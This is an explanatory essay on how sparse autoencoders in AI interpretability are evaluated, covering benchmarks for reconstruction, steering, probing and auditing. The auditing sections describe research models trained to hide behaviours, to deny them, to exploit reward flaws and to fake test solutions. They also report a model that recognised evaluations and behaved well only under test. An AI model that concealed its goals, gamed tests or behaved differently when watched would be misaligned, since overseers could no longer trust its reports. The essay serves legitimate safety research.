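The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. The second is the sum of the units' values multiplied by λ, much like the size penalty on a decision tree. The sum is a proxy for the number of active units, which is harder to optimise directly because it changes in jumps.

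Researchers usually compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active units, typically between 20 and 200 per token. One measure of reconstruction is *loss recovered*. Suppose a language model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) is 2.0 normally, 10.0 after replacing one layer's activations with zeros, and 2.2 after replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered (10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 97.5%, of the loss.

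This score doesn't involve a person or a task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited units could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active unit per token, by having a separate unit for every list of activations it might receive. This autoencoder would get the best possible score, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### How the penalty distorts the units

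A less extreme problem, *feature absorption*, affects real autoencoders. It arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the language model represents mammals with a pattern m and adds a second pattern p for pigs, where m and p have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activations for "pig" are then m + p.

A researcher would like one unit for m and one for p. Both would be active on "pig" with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the autoencoder could instead learn a single pig unit that combines the two patterns. Each unit's pattern must have length 1, so this unit's pattern is (m + p)/√2, and it needs a value of √2 to reconstruct m + p. The reconstruction is just as good, the penalty falls to about 1.41λ, and one unit is active instead of two.

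The mammal unit must now stay inactive on text about pigs. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate it will see dogs, horses and whales, and label it "mammals" without noticing that pigs are missing. Karvonen and colleagues describe a unit for words starting with S that might respond to only 95% of them because other units have absorbed an arbitrary 5%. If someone used a unit with gaps like these to watch for dangerous requests, it could miss the ones that mattered.

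Absorption is a direct result of rewarding sparsity, so an autoencoder can have more of it and a better score.

### Testing the usual score

To test how useful the usual score is, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. These included reconstruction, absorption, how well a language model could describe the units, and how well a single unit could detect a known concept. Most of the comparisons used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

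Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn concepts at several levels of generality at once, did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. They were worse at reconstruction than two simpler designs, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction, the usual score, would have rejected them. Widening the autoencoders from about 4,000 units to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every design but made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

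Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual score don't reliably bring better practical performance, though "practical" is a loose description because most of their other measures are also computed scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's evaluations and found serious faults in two, both of which involve switching units off. In *spurious correlation removal*, researchers start with a classifier that guesses people's professions partly from their gender, switch off the units most associated with gender, and see whether the classifier improves. In *targeted probe perturbation*, they switch off the units for one category and check whether only recognition of that category gets worse.

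Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the evaluation's random choices. The last column shows the smallest difference between two autoencoders' scores, with one run each, that is probably not due to chance.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with five units (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Describing units with a language model | 0.839 | 0.016 |
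| Spurious correlation removal (10 units off) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (50 units off) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last of these, one autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high as another. When Chanin switched off 500 units, scores on both of the faulty evaluations fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Some of SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders came from these two evaluations, so that evidence is now weaker. The advantages of Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and on detecting concepts don't depend on these evaluations.

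Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Reconstruction is the most repeatable score developers have, but that doesn't make it relevant to anything they want to do.

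Scores for how understandable the units are can also mislead. A language model typically writes a description of each unit, then uses the description to predict which texts will activate the unit. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how an autoencoder could score well on this test without being useful. Suppose 9,000 of its 10,000 units each respond to one particular pair of words, and the other 1,000 do nearly all the reconstruction in ways nobody can describe. About 90% of the units are easy to understand, but most of those active on a typical text are not. The team recommends giving more weight to units that are active more often.

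### Steering a model

Researchers can also judge an autoencoder by using it for a practical task and comparing it with simpler tools. One such task is *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so that it brings in a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. The concepts came from existing labels of autoencoder units, which should have favoured autoencoders.

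A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any one gets 0 overall. Wu and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
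|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | | 0.914 |

*Difference in means*, one of the simplest such methods, averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the direction to add. It beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Prompting the model worked far better for steering than either method.

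Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were part of the problem, since an automatic system wrote them and tended to miss abstract concepts. When they instead chose the unit that best separated some labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, so a unit's success at detecting a concept was a poor guide to whether it could produce that concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* with a new procedure that uses labelled data to select and label units. With this procedure, autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. The earlier result underrated autoencoders, because they contained useful units that the original procedure had failed to select. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, and needing labelled data removes one of the main attractions of a method that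 is supposed to find concepts without it. Jørgensen and Hansen also present evidence that steering may work without keeping the number of active units very small. If that holds up, developers have less reason to aim for sparsity in autoencoders used for steering.

### Detecting what a model represents

Researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder might help, because a probe that uses a few meaningful units is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets.

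One study simulated a practitioner who has several ordinary kinds of probe and picks whichever does best on held-out data. It then added autoencoder probes to the options and measured whether the practitioner's pick did any better on fresh data. This is a fairer test than comparing the best autoencoder probe with the best ordinary probe afterwards, since anyone who tries enough autoencoders will find one that happens to do well.

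With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one category was rare, and they did no better than an ordinary probe when many of the labels were wrong. They also tended to perform worse on unfamiliar data. One unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French translation because it responded only to the English words.

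The choice of baseline made a large difference. Autoencoder probes that read only a text's last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, letting the autoencoder probes use every token while the ordinary probes still read one raised this to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use every token too, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had better reconstruction scores, but their probes were not significantly better in ordinary conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

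Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a single safety-relevant task. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful requests, then tested them on different prompts with new *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. A single autoencoder unit couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 units could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

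The autoencoders had discarded information, which was part of the problem. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse on the new prompts, by 0.04 to 0.05. The team decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority but did not call autoencoders useless.

Autoencoders did help both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the units that best separated harmless from harmful prompts was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this difference between the sets before the main test, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, which led them to many mislabelled examples in a standard grammar dataset. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same problem, although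 the single unit was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### Whether these were the right tests

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the probing experiments are weaker evidence against autoencoders than critics suppose. In his view, the experiments tested the idea that a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few concepts. That idea could be false, in which case even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better.

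The tests also favour probes because an ordinary probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept the researcher wants, while the autoencoder learned its units without labels. It is therefore unsurprising that probes do better when good labelled examples are available.

Marks would look for uses where such examples don't exist. Suppose every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier trained on them may learn gender instead of profession, and the data can't separate the two. A researcher could inspect the units the classifier relies on and remove those that seem to be about gender. Marks and others had shown that this works. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought.

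Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied to Marks that a combination of evidence, rather than any single experiment, had changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, known faults such as absorption were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them should not be so hard. Both researchers still see promise in using autoencoders to discover things nobody was looking for, which a test built on labelled examples can't measure.

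### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers know what the behaviour is, so they can score the investigation, but the investigators have no labelled examples.

The best-known game, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), involved a model with a hidden objective that made it exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Autoencoders were among the tools that could reveal it. But the teams also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to train the objective into the model, and these were obviously suspicious. Marks has since acknowledged that searching the data by meaning, with no access to the model's internals, was a good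 baseline. Someone investigating a real model might not have such documents.

A human team can also play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Four teams are too few to compare a dozen tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate.

The models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a stronger or a weaker method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

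The agent could always chat with the model. In each condition except the baseline it also had one extra tool, so comparing that condition with the baseline shows how much the tool added to chat alone. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times per condition, or 896 times in all.

Three of the tools could get the model to say things it would not say in an ordinary chat. *Text completion* has it continue raw text, *user sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. In the assisted versions, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and ran them all.

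| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and any of these three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change the model's activations did less well than the best of these. On average, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone. Autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

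The tools did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI but hid this. Using chat alone, the agent discovered the scepticism in one of 16 investigations of one version of the model. With an autoencoder, it saw active units related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 investigations of the same model.

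### When good evidence doesn't help

Running thousands of investigations for every small change to a tool would be slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with a faster proxy, which tested whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this kind of test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

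One is that the agent didn't use the tools well. In two thirds of the investigations where unassisted text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

Tools also distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. An agent that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as one that hadn't.

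Even relevant evidence could be hard to interpret. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder revealed units related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue for anyone who already knew about the behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model was faking solutions. A proxy built with knowledge of the hidden behaviour can detect a clue much more easily than an investigator who has to think of the behaviour first. The same problem could affect any score that compares an explanation with a known answer.

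Studies that use language models in place of human participants have to show that the models behave like people, but this isn't necessary when the intended user is an AI agent. If a developer plans to have agents audit its models, the agents' success rate is the outcome of interest, so the test can be application-grounded without human participants. Tests with agents are also easy to repeat. AuditBench's 13 conditions required more than 11,000 investigations, which human auditors would not have had time for.

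The realism is also limited because the researchers put the behaviours in deliberately with narrow training, and faults that arise by accident may leave fainter traces. The results depended heavily on the type of training. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type of training produces models most like a future model with real faults. The tests also used only one fairly small agent, and a more capable one might make better use of an autoencoder's output.

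### Useful now, or true first

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) draws a general lesson from this record. Nanda and his colleagues had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction scores and felt they had learned little. They would have welcomed perfect reconstruction, but they couldn't say what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do. They learned much more once they tried practical tasks.

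They now recommend choosing a real goal, finding a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. They call this task a "proxy task", a term that already has other meanings. The task stands in for a problem with future AI systems that nobody can study yet.

The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team mention that the direction might have contained something that caused bad behaviour, but they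 think this is unlikely.

They acknowledge that a practical task can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every lie the model doesn't announce. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, and to change the task when that happens.

A commenter named Richard, replying to Google DeepMind, objected that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from the open-ended curiosity that leads to major discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before working them out. Others in the discussion answered that most progress comes from modest steps. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, since we don't hear about the curious people whose projects came to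 nothing.

Moshkovitz and colleagues generally want explanations tested on people's tasks, but they largely exempt research on model internals if its main aim is scientific understanding. This exemption fits the rule that evidence should match the claim. A researcher who claims only that a model represents a concept in a certain way doesn't have to show that anyone can use the finding. But many papers on autoencoders also include the claim that the work will make AI safer, which requires evidence that people can use the findings.

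The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Google DeepMind team counts a successful prediction as a measurable task. If researchers think a single direction in a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests, they can predict that removing the direction will stop the refusals, then test this by removing it. The experiment tests their understanding even if the result isn't useful. Reconstruction error doesn't give researchers a comparable prediction about what the model will do.

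Researchers still disagree about how early to apply practical tests. Autoencoders looked much better at steering a year after the first results, when Jørgensen and Hansen chose the units differently, which shows the risk of judging a method too soon. Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell a method's permanent limits from faults that someone will fix. But the Google DeepMind team think they would have made much faster progress in 2024 if they had measured it with practical tasks instead of reconstruction scores.

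The Google DeepMind team would let researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and extend it at most once if they have found nothing they can test. The team also describes a project that this rule might have ended early, in which researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then could they ask whether holding a model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak.
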